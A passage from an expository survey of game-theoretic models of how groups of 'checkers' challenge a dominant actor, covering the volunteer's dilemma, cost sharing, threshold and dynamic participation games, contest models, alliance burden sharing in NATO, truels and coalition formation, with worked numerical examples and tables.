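where T′(c) is how much the wait lengthens as the cost rises. The term h(c) measures how likely a partner is to have a cost just above c, given that its cost is not lower. A checker with the lowest possible cost acts at once. For any other given cost, the wait is proportional to the number of partners.

Adding checkers therefore makes each one slower to act, but a larger group is also more likely to include a checker with a low cost. With a benefit of 10, costs between 0 and 8 and a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, a checker with a cost of 4 waits 2.2 years if it has one partner and almost 20 years if it has nine. But in a group of ten the lowest cost is usually below 1, and a checker with a cost of 1 waits eight months. The average time before the first challenge is 2.5 years with two checkers, 2.1 with three, 0.8 with ten and 0.4 with twenty.

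Here too the result depends on the lowest possible cost. If costs range from 3 to 5, the average delay rises from 2.9 years with two checkers to 4.2 with ten, and levels off at about 4.3. Bergstrom (2017), in *The Good Samaritan and Traffic on the Road to Jericho*, finds a similar contrast when potential helpers come one at a time upon someone in trouble. If the helpers are identical, then above a certain level of traffic, more traffic makes each helper less likely to stop and leaves the expected wait unchanged. If their costs of stopping differ, more traffic shortens the expected wait.

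In Bliss and Nalebuff's equilibrium, a challenge always comes eventually, and only one checker bears the burden of it, the one for which that burden is lightest. The drawback is delay, and the model leaves out the dominant actor's growth, which can make delay much more harmful.

Checkers also may not behave this way. Bilodeau and Slivinski object that this endless waiting game, too, has equilibria in which one player, possibly one with a high cost of acting, acts at once and the rest never do. Myatt and Wallace, in *An evolutionary analysis of the volunteer's dilemma*, study what happens when players repeatedly revise their choices, usually but not always for the better. Over the long run, the group may come to rely on a player with a relatively high cost because relying on that player is more stable. A country that has always led the resistance may thus keep leading it even after another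 could do so at a lower cost.

Rivalry to be first can shorten the wait. In Barbieri and colleagues' broader model, the players belong to several groups of equal size, and only the group whose member acts first receives the benefit. Each player hopes that someone else in its own group will act, but while it waits, another group may act first. If the same players form more, smaller groups, a player with any given cost of acting moves sooner. This could apply to two alliances that each want to take the dominant actor's territory or markets. It does not apply when a successful challenge protects everyone equally.

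### More failure, yet higher average payoffs

The risk of failure only partly measures how well the checkers do. Battaglini and Palfrey (2025) prove in *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma* that when the game has private costs, the average payoff per person always increases with group size, even where the chance of success falls. A member with any given cost never does worse in a larger group. Members with very low costs may gain nothing, but those with high enough costs always gain.

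A checker that challenges gets v − c, however many other checkers there are. A checker that stays out gets v multiplied by the chance that somebody else acts, which by the cutoff equation equals v − c*. As the group grows, c* falls, so the payoff from staying out rises. In very large groups, c* approaches the lowest possible cost, and every checker can expect about v minus that cost.

With a benefit of 10 and challenge costs between 3 and 5, a lone checker always challenges and gets 6 on average. In a group of ten, the dominant actor goes unchallenged 29 per cent of the time, yet each checker gets about 6.8 on average. Each checker challenges only 12 per cent of the time, and the savings in challenge costs outweigh the losses from inaction.

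This benefits the checkers but not the others who rely on them. People who would suffer if the dominant actor won, but who cannot challenge it themselves, get no share of the savings and would prefer the lone checker. Even the ten checkers do far worse than they could. If the one with the lowest cost always acted and the others stayed out, their average payoff would be about 9.7.

The result also assumes that each additional checker gains as much from success as the existing ones do. If the checkers instead divide a fixed benefit, the average payoff must eventually fall, because each one's share shrinks towards zero as more join.

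### When challengers share the cost

In all these games, a challenger bears its full cost even if others join it. Often, though, having others join lowers each challenger's cost. In *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma*, Weesie and Franzen (1998) give the example of bystanders who step in to protect the victim of a crime. Each is less likely to get hurt when more of them step in. Their model again assumes identical checkers with known costs, but it divides a fixed total cost c equally among all who volunteer, so two challengers bear c/2 each and three bear c/3.

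Sharing the cost equally makes each checker more willing to challenge, and the group more likely to succeed, at every group size. It also raises the average payoff. In the three-checker game with a benefit of 10 and a cost of 4, each checker averages 7.7 in the mixed equilibrium, compared with 6 without sharing. But Weesie and Franzen prove that the chance of success still falls as the group grows, towards a limit below one. Sharing lowers a checker's cost only if others also act, and in that case the checker would have done better to stay out.

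They also consider a lottery in which one randomly chosen volunteer bears the whole burden. Checkers that care only about average payoffs would treat the two methods alike. Those that dislike risk would volunteer more often if they shared the burden, and those that like risk would volunteer more often with the lottery. Psychologists have found that people tend to take more risks to avoid losses than to make gains, so Weesie and Franzen suggest that a lottery may work better when the aim is to prevent a harm. As in the game without sharing, the best method would be a lottery among all the checkers, including those that would rather not volunteer.

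In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies*, Amir, Machowska and Tian (2025) make costs fall much faster as more people volunteer. They set the benefit at 1, so c is the cost of acting alone as a fraction of the benefit. When k people volunteer, each bears a cost of c^k. If c is 0.4, the cost is 0.4 for a lone volunteer, 0.16 each for two and 0.064 each for three. The next table shows the chance that nobody challenges in the mixed equilibrium under each of the three cost rules when c is 0.4.

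| Checkers | Each challenger pays the full cost | Challengers divide the cost equally | Each of k challengers pays c^k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Limit in very large groups | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

At this cost, larger groups do worse under all three rules. But Amir and colleagues prove that under the third rule, the effect of group size depends on c. When c is low enough, each additional checker beyond two makes a challenge more likely. In a middle range, adding checkers first lowers the chance of success and then raises it. When c is high, each additional checker lowers the chance of success, as under equal sharing. Calculated from the formula, the boundaries between these ranges are about 0.15 and 0.35. In all three ranges, each checker is less likely to act in a larger group.

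The reversal makes little practical difference to the risk that nobody acts. When c is 0.1, that risk is only about 1 in 8,000 with two checkers and less than 1 in 800,000 with ten. Throughout the low and middle ranges, it never exceeds 5 per cent in a group of any size. Sharing the cost matters far more. If c is 0.3, ten checkers all stay out 26 per cent of the time when each bears the full cost, but only 2 per cent of the time when their costs fall as c^k.

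The rule c^k is also a strong assumption. When c is 0.1, a second volunteer cuts the first one's cost from 0.1 to 0.01, so their combined cost is only 0.02. When c is above 0.5, two volunteers have a higher combined cost than one would alone, and each would bear less if they split the cost of one challenge equally. A low c therefore means both that challenging alone has a low cost and that companions reduce that cost sharply, and the model cannot separate the two effects. With ten checkers and a c of 0.1, each challenges about three times in four, because it expects so many others to join that its own cost would be almost zero.

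These savings also change what is best for the group. When each volunteer bears the full cost, a single challenger is always best. When each of k volunteers bears a cost of c^k, it is best for either one checker or all of them to act. For two checkers and a c of 0.1, the combined payoff is 1.90 if exactly one acts and 1.98 if both do. The mixed equilibrium yields almost 1.98, so checkers that act independently can do better than checkers that agree on a single challenger. Amir and colleagues find that acting independently has this advantage only when both c and the group are small.

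When challengers share the cost equally, the total is the same however many take part, so the group as a whole has no reason to prefer one challenger to several. But *On the repeated volunteer's dilemma with equal cost sharing (2026)* shows that when the game is played once and nobody randomises, every equilibrium has a single volunteer, because a second could withdraw and avoid its share of the cost. If the same checkers face the task repeatedly and care enough about the future, they can sustain any number of volunteers by threatening to stop cooperating with those who withdraw.

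Amir and colleagues apply their model to whistleblowing and to the fight against piracy. An employer can easily retaliate against one whistleblower but finds it harder to punish many, and several accusers are more credible than one. They point to Psst, a nonprofit that lawyers founded to help whistleblowers come forward together. Off Somalia, each navy in a coalition against piracy could limit its patrols to part of the danger zone and specialise in certain tasks, and many warships might deter attacks and reduce the need for patrols. Amir and colleagues expect a larger number of affected countries to make a coalition more likely if pirates are easy to restrain, but less likely if pirates are well armed and hard to find.

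They regard these savings as the most natural explanation when larger groups are more likely to act. Private differences in cost would produce the same pattern, so the number of challengers is better evidence of which explanation is right. If only private costs matter, few checkers act even in a large group. In the example with twenty checkers whose costs range from 0 to 1, an average of 1.8 act. Large savings from acting together should instead bring in many challengers at once, as when a coalition of Western navies intervened off Somalia. But a large coalition may also form because no single navy could do the job, and the model assumes that one could.

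## If several must act, does their number still help?

A checker's help in a joint challenge is wasted if too few others join for the challenge to succeed, or if enough others join that it would have succeeded anyway. In a large group, the chance that one checker's help decides the outcome may be small. But a larger group also has more potential challengers and, if the burden of acting varies, more members for whom it is light. Which effect is stronger depends mainly on how many challengers success requires and whether that number rises with group size.

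### A fixed threshold

In Palfrey and Rosenthal's threshold game without refunds, a checker is pivotal when its partners fall exactly one short of the threshold. If the threshold is two and each of a checker's n − 1 partners challenges with probability p, the checker is pivotal with probability (n − 1)p(1 − p)^(n−2). With a cost of 4 and a benefit of 10, that probability must again equal 0.4 in a mixed equilibrium.

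When one challenger is enough, a checker is less likely to be pivotal the more willing its partners are to act. When success takes two, its chance of being pivotal first rises with their willingness and then falls, because it can't succeed if no partner acts and isn't needed if two others do. For three checkers the condition is 2p(1 − p) = 0.4, which has two solutions, 0.28 and 0.72. The lower one is a tipping point. If the checkers expect one another to challenge slightly more often than that, each prefers to challenge, and their willingness rises to 0.72. If they expect slightly less, each prefers to stay out, and they reach the equilibrium where nobody acts. Nöldeke and Peña study the higher solution, which is stable and gives the checkers their highest average payoff and best chance of success. The table shows the results for a threshold of two.

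| Checkers | Chance of success, cost 4 | Chance of success, cost 1 | Average number of challengers, cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 3.4 |
| 7 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.92 | 3.5 |
| Limit in very large groups | 0 | 0.87 | 3.6 |

With a cost of 4, adding an eighth checker removes any chance of a challenge, because the probability that a checker is pivotal has a ceiling, whatever its partners do. The ceiling is 0.5 in a group of three, just above 0.4 in a group of seven, and just below 0.4 in a group of eight, which is too low to make challenging worthwhile at any value of p. Even the group of seven is precarious, because its members challenge with a probability of 0.18 and would all stop if they came to expect a probability below 0.15 from one another.

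With a threshold of two, the ceiling never falls below 0.37, so checkers with a cost under 3.7 have some chance of success in a group of any size. A higher threshold lowers the ceiling. In Nöldeke and Peña's own example, success requires six challengers and the cost is a fifth of the benefit. The chance of success falls as the group grows and is zero in any group of more than 22.

At a cost of 1, larger groups fail more often even though more of their members challenge on average. In a group of three, each checker challenges with a probability of 0.95, so the number of challengers hardly varies. In a very large group, each checker seldom challenges and the number varies much more, so fewer than two challenge 13 per cent of the time despite an average of 3.6. Nöldeke and Peña prove that whenever the cost is low enough, sufficiently large groups both fail more often and incur a higher total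 cost. When two challengers are needed, the cost must be below about 11 per cent of the benefit for this to happen.

### When the threshold grows with the group

Identical costs are again the worst case for large groups. *Organizing for Collective Action* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) analyses a threshold game in which each checker knows only its own cost, and costs can be as low as zero. The threshold, m, can rise with the number of checkers, n. A checker challenges if its cost is below a cutoff, which again equals the benefit multiplied by the probability of being pivotal. When m is above one, a cutoff of zero is always an equilibrium, so Battaglini and Palfrey look for the highest equilibrium cutoff.

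They prove that the outcome depends on how m grows compared with n^(2/3), which quadruples when the group becomes eight times as large. If m grows more slowly than that, or not at all, the probability of success at the highest cutoff approaches 1 as the group grows. If m grows faster, zero is the only possible cutoff once the group is large enough, so success is impossible however low some of the checkers' costs are.

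The power of two thirds comes from an upper and a lower limit on the cutoff. If m checkers challenge on average, the actual number typically differs from m by about √m, so the chance that a given checker is pivotal is about 0.4/√m. With a benefit of v, the cutoff can therefore be no higher than about 0.4v/√m. It must also be high enough that a fraction m/n of the checkers have costs below it, which requires a cutoff of m/n if costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. So m/n can be at most about 0.4v/√m, which means that m can be at most about (0.4vn)^(2/3). Other distributions of costs change the constant but not the power, provided that costs close to zero are neither absent nor extremely common.

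The next table compares two ways the threshold might grow. In one, a twentieth of the checkers must act. In the other, the threshold is the square root of the number of checkers, which grows more slowly than n^(2/3). The benefit is 0.5 and costs range from 0 to 1.

| Checkers | Threshold of one in twenty | Chance of success | Square-root threshold | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.76 | 10 | 0 |
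| 400 | 20 | 0.40 | 20 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0 | 100 | 0.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.97 |

The two rules set the same threshold for 400 checkers, but above that size they lead to opposite results. Under the one-in-twenty rule, even 420 checkers have no chance of a successful challenge. They fail even though a challenge would benefit the group. If 500 out of 10,000 checkers challenged, they would lose at most 500 in total, and the group would gain 5,000.

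The theorem describes what happens as a group grows and doesn't predict whether a particular group will succeed. In this example, a hundred checkers with a threshold of 10 fail even though their threshold follows the favourable rule, and a hundred with a threshold of 5 usually succeed even though theirs follows the unfavourable one. Applying the theorem requires knowing why the number of checkers is changing. If new states join with their own armies, the threshold stays the same and success eventually becomes almost certain, but if existing states split up, the threshold rises in proportion to their number and success eventually becomes impossible.

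Even the favourable case needs some checkers with costs close to zero. If challenging costs every checker at least a tenth of the benefit, a checker will act only if its chance of being pivotal is at least 0.1. In a very large group, the chance cannot be that high if success takes more than 16 challengers, and adding checkers does not raise that limit of 16.

These results also assume that the checkers cannot communicate. Battaglini and Palfrey show that an organisation that only collects offers of help before anyone acts can keep success possible in groups of thousands, though it does not change what happens as the group grows without bound.

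### Joining one after another

Alliances and protests usually form over months or years, and those who have not joined can see who has. After the United Nations adopted its climate convention in 1992, countries took an average of 810 days to ratify it, and more than a year passed before a quarter of them had done so. *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) mentions this case and extends the authors' threshold game to any number of periods. In each period, the checkers that have not joined see how many others have and decide whether to join. A checker that joins takes on its burden immediately and cannot withdraw.

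In the dynamic game, where checkers can watch one another, it is never an equilibrium for everyone to stay out, unlike in the game with a single chance to act. Suppose success takes two challengers. Once one checker has joined, the others face a volunteer's dilemma, and one of them will eventually complete the challenge if its own cost is below the benefit. A checker with a very low cost therefore gains by going first, even if it expects nobody to join at the same time. The same reasoning then applies to a threshold of three, and so on.

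Waiting also creates a new way for the challenge to fail. A checker that would have to make a moderate sacrifice to join prefers to see whether others join first. If few do, it learns that joining would require more sacrifice from them than it had hoped, though it cannot tell the unwilling from those only procrastinating. The remaining checkers may become so pessimistic that even the one that would sacrifice the least will not join next. Then nobody joins and nobody learns anything new, so the challenge is never completed and the early joiners' sacrifices achieve nothing.

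Battaglini and Palfrey prove that whenever success takes more than one checker but not all of them, every equilibrium carries some risk that the process stalls, even if enough checkers would gain more from success than they would lose by acting. The proof assumes that some checkers might lose more than they would gain. When one checker is enough, the process can be delayed but cannot stall in this way.

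The extra time matters less in very large groups, where the outcome again depends on whether the threshold grows faster or more slowly than n^(2/3). If it grows more slowly, then in some equilibria enough checkers join in the first period almost every time. If it grows faster, every checker's expected payoff approaches zero in all equilibria. A long campaign may therefore help a few governments that would otherwise each wait for the rest, but it will not help a mass movement that needs a fixed share of the population to join.

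In this model the dominant actor does nothing while the challengers gather. *On dynamic deterrence in collective protests* (Jehiel and Leduc, 2026) adds a government that chooses when to repress a growing protest. The threat of punishment weakens as the crowd grows, because each person is safer in a larger crowd. The government has reason to hold back while punishment would still deter people, and this limits how large the protest can become. If activists cannot see exactly how many have joined, the government may wait longer to keep them uncertain, and the protest can then grow too large for repression to work.

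### When almost everyone must act

An embargo may survive if one or two countries keep trading with the target, but not if five do. *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups* (Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke, 2024) analyses a game in which the group succeeds only if no more than a fixed number of players shirk. Each new member therefore raises the number who must act by one. This threshold grows much faster than n^(2/3), yet large groups can do well. If the cost is a tenth of the benefit, the chance of success in very large groups approaches 99.4 per cent when the group can succeed despite one shirker, and 93.7 per cent when it can succeed despite four.

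This result differs from Battaglini and Palfrey's because of the checkers' costs. In the shirker's dilemma, every player has the same cost, which is below the benefit, so all of them could be willing to act. Battaglini and Palfrey assume that some checkers have costs above the benefit and will never challenge, which rules out near-universal participation in a large group. When nearly everyone takes part, the number of absentees varies little, so each player still has a fair chance of being pivotal. In the equilibrium Peña and colleagues study, each player's probability of acting rises toward one as the group grows.

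Adding members always lowers the average payoff, and it may raise or lower the chance of success, depending on the cost. Suppose a challenge can succeed with one member absent and brings a benefit of 10. At a cost of 4, the chance of success falls from 81 per cent with three checkers to 71 per cent with seven, and is zero with eight. At a cost of 1, it rises from 99.2 per cent with three checkers towards 99.4 per cent as the group grows.

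The cooperation also becomes more fragile. Peña and colleagues assume that the more successful behaviour spreads through a population, and find that the range of starting points from which cooperation can establish itself shrinks to nothing as groups grow. With a cost of 1 and room for one absentee, a group of three will reach the cooperative equilibrium if each member expects the others to act with a probability above 5 per cent. In a group of a hundred, that probability must exceed 96 per cent. A large embargo could therefore hold for years and then collapse after a slight loss of confidence.

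One example from Peña and colleagues is the Arabian babbler, a songbird that lives in groups. When a sentinel spots an approaching raptor, the other birds can hide in a thicket or fly up and join the sentinel in calling at it. They join in more than 80 per cent of their responses. Hidden birds are least vigilant when they come out, so a raptor has reason to stay if enough of them have hidden. The researchers think the number of birds that hide is what matters to the raptor, but they acknowledge that the example is an imperfect fit because the first bird to emerge faces more danger than the rest.

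### When every bit of effort counts

Diplomatic pressure and lobbying rarely have an exact threshold, so the total-effort rule suits them better. Let X be the checkers' total effort and D the dominant actor's strength, fixed at 1. Suppose the challenge succeeds with probability X/(X + D) and each checker gains 4 from success.

If each unit of effort costs 1, a checker adds effort until another unit would raise its expected benefit by only 1. That happens when 4/(X + 1)² = 1, so total effort X is 1 and the chance of success is 0.5. The total is the same for any number of checkers, as in the earlier total-effort example with constant costs.

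The result changes if each further unit of effort costs a checker more than the last. Suppose that x units cost x²/2, so that the marginal cost (the cost of one further unit) is x. A lone checker again supplies 1 unit. If two checkers supplied half a unit each, the total would be the same, but each would have a marginal cost of only 0.5 and would want to do more. They stop at 0.70 each, for a total of 1.39 and a success rate of 58 per cent. The table extends the calculation to larger groups and to checkers that split a total benefit of 4 equally.

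| Checkers | Each gains 4, constant marginal cost | Each gains 4, rising marginal cost | Benefit divided, constant marginal cost | Benefit divided, rising marginal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.50 |

When marginal cost is constant, dividing the benefit among the checkers produces Olson's paradox in full. Four checkers would each gain only 1 from certain success, so even the first unit of effort isn't worth its cost. When marginal cost rises with effort, the lower marginal cost of each checker's effort exactly offsets the smaller share of the benefit.

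Checkers still free-ride even where having more of them helps. When each gains 4 and marginal cost rises, ten checkers supply 0.28 units each, compared with 1 from a lone checker. If the ten maximised their joint gain, they would succeed 87 per cent of the time rather than 74 per cent.

*Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, by Esteban and Ray, proves a general result of this kind for competing groups, where each group's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. The result depends on α, the elasticity of marginal cost, which is the percentage by which marginal cost rises when effort rises by 1 per cent. α is 0 for constant marginal cost and 1 for the cost x²/2. The prize can have a public part, which every member enjoys in full, and a private part, which the members divide. A larger group is more likely to win if the public part makes up at least 1 − α of what each member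 receives. The two columns of the table in which success stays at 0.50 are the borderline cases. If α is above 1, larger groups win more often even when they have to divide the whole prize.

Esteban and Ray consider rising marginal cost the normal case. Each extra hour a person gives up leaves less time for everything else, and someone who cannot borrow freely has to sacrifice increasingly important spending. They expect costs to rise less steeply for rich groups that can substitute money for time, which would help to explain why lobbies for tariffs are often small while campaigns over welfare are broad. They also see a conflict between Olson's claim that smaller groups are more effective and the old advice to divide and conquer, because if Olson were right, splitting the opposition would strengthen it.

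Members of larger groups do better on average when the prize is wholly public, but worse when it is wholly private, even if their group wins more often. In the last column of the table, a lone checker has an expected payoff of 1.5, while ten checkers with the same chance of success receive only about 0.2 each.

So far, the dominant actor's strength has been fixed. Esteban and Ray let the opposing groups adjust their effort when one group grows, and their condition still holds. Suppose the dominant actor also gains 4 from winning and has the same effort costs as a single checker. With an undivided benefit and rising marginal cost, the checkers' chance of success is 0.59 with two checkers, 0.67 with four and 0.76 with ten. These chances are slightly higher than before because the dominant actor reduces its effort as its prospects worsen. With constant marginal cost, the chance remains 0.50.

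This assumes that the dominant actor gains no more from defeating ten checkers than from defeating one. If it wins at their expense, each additional checker may increase its gain. Suppose it gains 4 per checker. With rising marginal cost, its effort then keeps pace with theirs, and the checkers' chance of success is 0.50 however many there are, so a larger group has no advantage. With constant marginal cost, their chance falls to 0.33 with two checkers, 0.20 with four and 0.09 with ten.

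Esteban and Ray's result also relies on the first small amount of effort costing almost nothing, so that every member of even a huge group finds it worthwhile to contribute a little. Pecorino and Temimi (2008), in *The Group Size Paradox Revisited*, add a small fixed cost of taking part and find that large groups then fail to provide the public good if it is sufficiently rival, meaning that each member's benefit shrinks enough as others join. Conlon and Pecorino (2022), in *Public good provision with participation costs*, correct the earlier paper's claim that large groups would still provide goods with low rivalry. They show that provision fails in large enough groups whenever the benefit per person from a given total contribution falls towards zero as the group grows, however slowly. Members may gain more and more from what others contribute, but the difference any one member makes becomes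 too small to justify the fixed cost.

A fixed cost of 0.1 has a large effect in the example with rising marginal cost and D held at 1. If the checkers divide the benefit, nobody contributes once there are seven or more, whereas without the fixed cost they would succeed half the time at any group size. If each gains the full 4, only five checkers find it worthwhile to take part, and the chance of success stays at 68 per cent however many others could join. Real challengers can seldom avoid such a cost, because a dominant actor may retaliate against anyone who openly opposes it, even those who contribute very little.

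## How do unequal strength and rivalry change the checkers' incentives?

Real checkers differ in size, and many are rivals. A large country usually has more to lose than its smaller neighbours if a dominant actor wins. Each may also worry about what the others will do once the threat has gone. Unequal stakes make it easier to predict who will bear the burden of a challenge. Rivalry can do more harm, because a checker that fears its partners may prefer to leave the dominant actor alone even when a challenge requires no sacrifice.

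### Why the largest ally pays the most

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, imagined two allied countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, that can buy defence at the same price but value it differently. Suppose a unit costs 4. Big Atlantis values each further unit at 12 minus the number of units already in place, and Little Atlantis values it half as much. Alone, Big Atlantis would buy 8 units and Little Atlantis 4. Once they ally, each benefits from whatever the other buys. Big Atlantis still buys 8 units. Beyond that, more defence is worth at most 2 per unit to Little Atlantis, less than the price, so it buys none and gets a third of the total benefit without paying. A little more defence would be worth 6 per unit to the two countries together, more than the price, so they have less than they would choose jointly.

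The split is less extreme if Little Atlantis spends some of the money it saves on extra defence. But Olson and Zeckhauser show that the country with the larger stake still normally pays a larger share of the cost than it receives of the benefit. That country can gain little by bargaining. If it threatens to withhold its forces, it endangers what it values more than its ally does, and even if the threat worked, a small ally could add only a little.

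They tested the idea on the 14 NATO members for which they had 1964 figures. Countries with larger economies tended to spend a larger percentage of their national product on defence, with a rank correlation of 0.49. The United States spent 9.0 per cent and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. Portugal was the main exception. It had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7 per cent, second only to the United States. Without Portugal, the correlation would be about 0.73.

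Olson and Zeckhauser note that a country that arms partly for its own purposes has less reason to rely on its allies. Portugal's spending fits this qualification, because it was fighting an independence movement in Angola and its forces served that purpose as well as the alliance's. By the same reasoning, Olson and Zeckhauser conclude that an alliance may, paradoxically, grow stronger as it becomes less harmonious, because allies that suspect one another may keep larger forces in case they come into conflict, though they will coordinate less well.

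The pattern of unequal burdens in NATO has come and gone. In *Tullock contest alliances with proportional prize-sharing agreements*, Boudreau and Sanders review studies that find it up to 1966, when the alliance relied mainly on nuclear deterrence, which protected every member at once. It disappeared after 1967, when NATO planned to meet a limited attack with conventional forces and each country's own spending did more to protect it. The pattern returned in the 2000s and was still present in 2020. Unequal stakes therefore lead to unequal burdens mainly when one country's effort can replace another's.

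### Finding a member who can act

If the checker with the most at stake bears the burden for the others, a group does better when it has a member willing and able to do so, and larger groups are more likely to have one. Suppose one person in a hundred has both the motive and the means to provide a public good alone. Oliver and Marwell, in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, calculate that the chance of including such a person is about 10 per cent for a group of 10, about 60 per cent for a group of 100, and almost 100 per cent for a group of 1,000.

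A larger group may also need fewer contributors, and a few large contributors are easier to bring together than many small ones. In another of their examples, a group has to raise $125 and the average member is willing to give $5. If everyone would give $5, it takes 25 people, whatever the size of the group. If some would give a little more and others a little less, the 20 most generous members are enough in a group of 100, 17 in a group of 1,000, and 16 in a group of 10,000. If a few people would give several times the average, the numbers fall to 15, 9 and 7.

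Both examples assume that the good costs the same however many people benefit from it. Oliver and Marwell agree with Olson that larger groups do worse when the cost rises in proportion to the number of people who benefit. Stopping a dominant actor is often closer to the fixed-cost case, since an army that defeats an invader also protects countries further from the border at little extra cost.

But Oliver and Marwell treat what each person is willing to give as fixed, so their calculation shows only whether a group has enough able members, not whether those members will act. In a group of 1,000, about ten people could each provide the good alone, and they would face a volunteer's dilemma among themselves.

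A newcomer with a small stake can weaken a group. *Technological Determinants of the Group-Size Paradox* (Kolmar and Rommeswinkel, 2011) studies competing groups whose members value victory differently. In its model of unequal members, spreading the same effort over more people does not in itself make a group stronger. How much a newcomer must care about winning to strengthen the group then depends on how far the members' efforts complement one another, as those of an army and a navy might.

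Suppose two checkers value success at 2 and 8. If one member's effort can fully replace another's, the group fights only as hard as its most motivated member wants to, so a third checker raises the chance of success only if it values success at more than 8. In the model, that minimum falls to 4 with the intermediate degree of complementarity that economists call Cobb-Douglas, and to 3.2 if each effort is almost useless without the others. When efforts are complementary, a newcomer below the minimum lowers the chance of success because its weak effort makes everyone else's less effective.

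### Who moves first

When several attackers threaten several checkers, the order in which the checkers move can determine how many attackers they stop. Konrad (2024), in *The collective security dilemma of preemptive strikes*, considers players who can sometimes neutralise raiders before the raiders strike. Some players are more attractive targets than others. Konrad finds that the fewest raids occur when the least attractive target moves first and the most attractive one moves last.

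For example, three raiders threaten a rich, a middling and a poor country. Each raider attacks a different country, starting with the richest. Each country has one chance to stop one raider, and would lose less by doing so than it would in a raid. The rich country is safe only if all three raiders are stopped, the middling one if at most one is left, and the poor one if at most two are left.

If the rich country moves first, it does nothing. Even if it and the middling country each stopped a raider, the poor country would be safe and would leave the third alone. The middling country also does nothing, because if it stopped one raider, the poor country would not stop another. The poor country stops one raider to save itself, and the other two attack.

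In the opposite order, the poor country knows that if it leaves all three raiders in place, neither of the other countries will be able to save itself, so neither will act. It therefore stops one. The middling country can then make itself safe by stopping another, and the rich country stops the last, so no raids take place. The countries have the same costs and stakes in both cases, but in the second case each strike gives the next country a reason to act.

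### A duel among three

The countries in that example do not mind if the others survive, but in a three-way duel each player wants to be the only survivor. Let A hit its target 50 per cent of the time, B 80 per cent and C every time. They fire in that order until one is left. C is the dominant actor, and A and B are the checkers. Firing carries no penalty, and A may choose not to fire.

Once one player has died, the other two fight a duel. In that duel, a player with hit rate p who fires first at an opponent with hit rate q survives with probability p/(p + q − pq) (Mastrakoulis and Kehagias, 2024, *Static Nuel Games with Terminal Payoff*). Against B, A therefore survives with probability 5/9 if A fires first and 1/9 if B does.

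If A holds its fire, B shoots at C, because C would otherwise kill B, who is a more dangerous opponent to C than A is. B hits four times in five, which gives A the first shot in a duel with B. If B misses, C kills B, and A has one shot at C before C can kill A. A's chance of survival is therefore 0.8 × 5/9 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 0.54.

Suppose instead that A shoots at C. If A misses, the game continues as if it had held its fire, and its chance of survival is 0.54. If A hits, B shoots first in the duel, and A's chance drops to 1/9. Overall, A survives with probability 0.5 × 1/9 + 0.5 × 0.54, or about 0.33.

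| A's first move | A survives | B survives | C survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Shoot at C | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Shoot at B | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.55 |

If A shot at C, it would halve C's chance of survival, but B's chance would rise by more than C's fell. A holds back because its own success would hurt it, whereas a checker in the volunteer's dilemma holds back to avoid the burden of acting.

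In Mastrakoulis and Kehagias's model, players must shoot. They prove that when three players have unequal skill, each player's best choice is to shoot at the stronger of its two opponents. Being the strongest can therefore be a disadvantage. With hit rates of 50, 70 and 95 per cent, the strongest player survives only 7 per cent of the time if the weakest starts. But a large enough lead in skill restores the advantage. A player with a 90 per cent hit rate wins at least 62 per cent of the time against opponents with rates of 10 and 20 per cent, whoever starts.

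Adding a fourth player can unite the weaker ones. In one of Mastrakoulis and Kehagias's examples, three players have hit rates of 5, 10 and 15 per cent and the fourth hits 70 per cent of the time. All three weak players shoot at the strongest. Each gains from hitting it, because the survivors would all be poor shots with none dominant. The weakest player's chance of winning is about 0.30 if it hits the strongest and 0.18 if it misses. Player A in the three-way duel had the opposite incentive, since a hit cut its chance of winning from 0.54 to 0.11.

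Even so, in a full round of shots, at least one of the three hits the strongest player only 27 per cent of the time. The strongest player still wins between 49 and 67 per cent of games, depending on who starts.

Mastrakoulis and Kehagias regard such solidarity as unrepresentative. In their example with hit rates of 80, 40, 85 and 50 per cent, only the weakest player shoots at the strongest. The player with a rate of 80 per cent shoots at the one with 50, who is shooting at the weakest. The four effectively form two teams, and each player protects its teammate by shooting at whoever threatens it. In a five-player example with rates from 4 to 25 per cent, again only the weakest shoots at the strongest. Adding checkers therefore does not reliably add challengers to the dominant actor when the checkers also target one another.

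### Fear of the next-strongest actor

In *Coalition Formation in Non-democracies* (2008), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin examine this fear without a shooting order or luck. Each actor has a fixed strength. Any group with more than half the total strength can remove everyone else, but its members cannot make binding promises not to turn on one another later. Each actor wants above all to avoid removal, and then to hold a larger share of the remaining power.

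Suppose three actors, A, B and C, have strengths of 3, 4 and 5. A and B together have 7 of the 12 units and could remove C. But B would then be stronger than A and would remove it, so A refuses to join. If A or B instead joined C against the other, C would then remove its partner. All three therefore survive, including C, even though A and B could remove it without losses.

If there is also a fourth actor, D, with a strength of 10, then A, B and C have 12 of the 22 units, enough to remove D. This time they can safely combine, because once D is gone they are back in the three-actor case, where mutual distrust stops any two of them from joining against the third. None of them would do better by siding with D, because D is stronger than any two of them together and would remove its partners afterwards. A, B and C can act against D as long as its strength is below 12.

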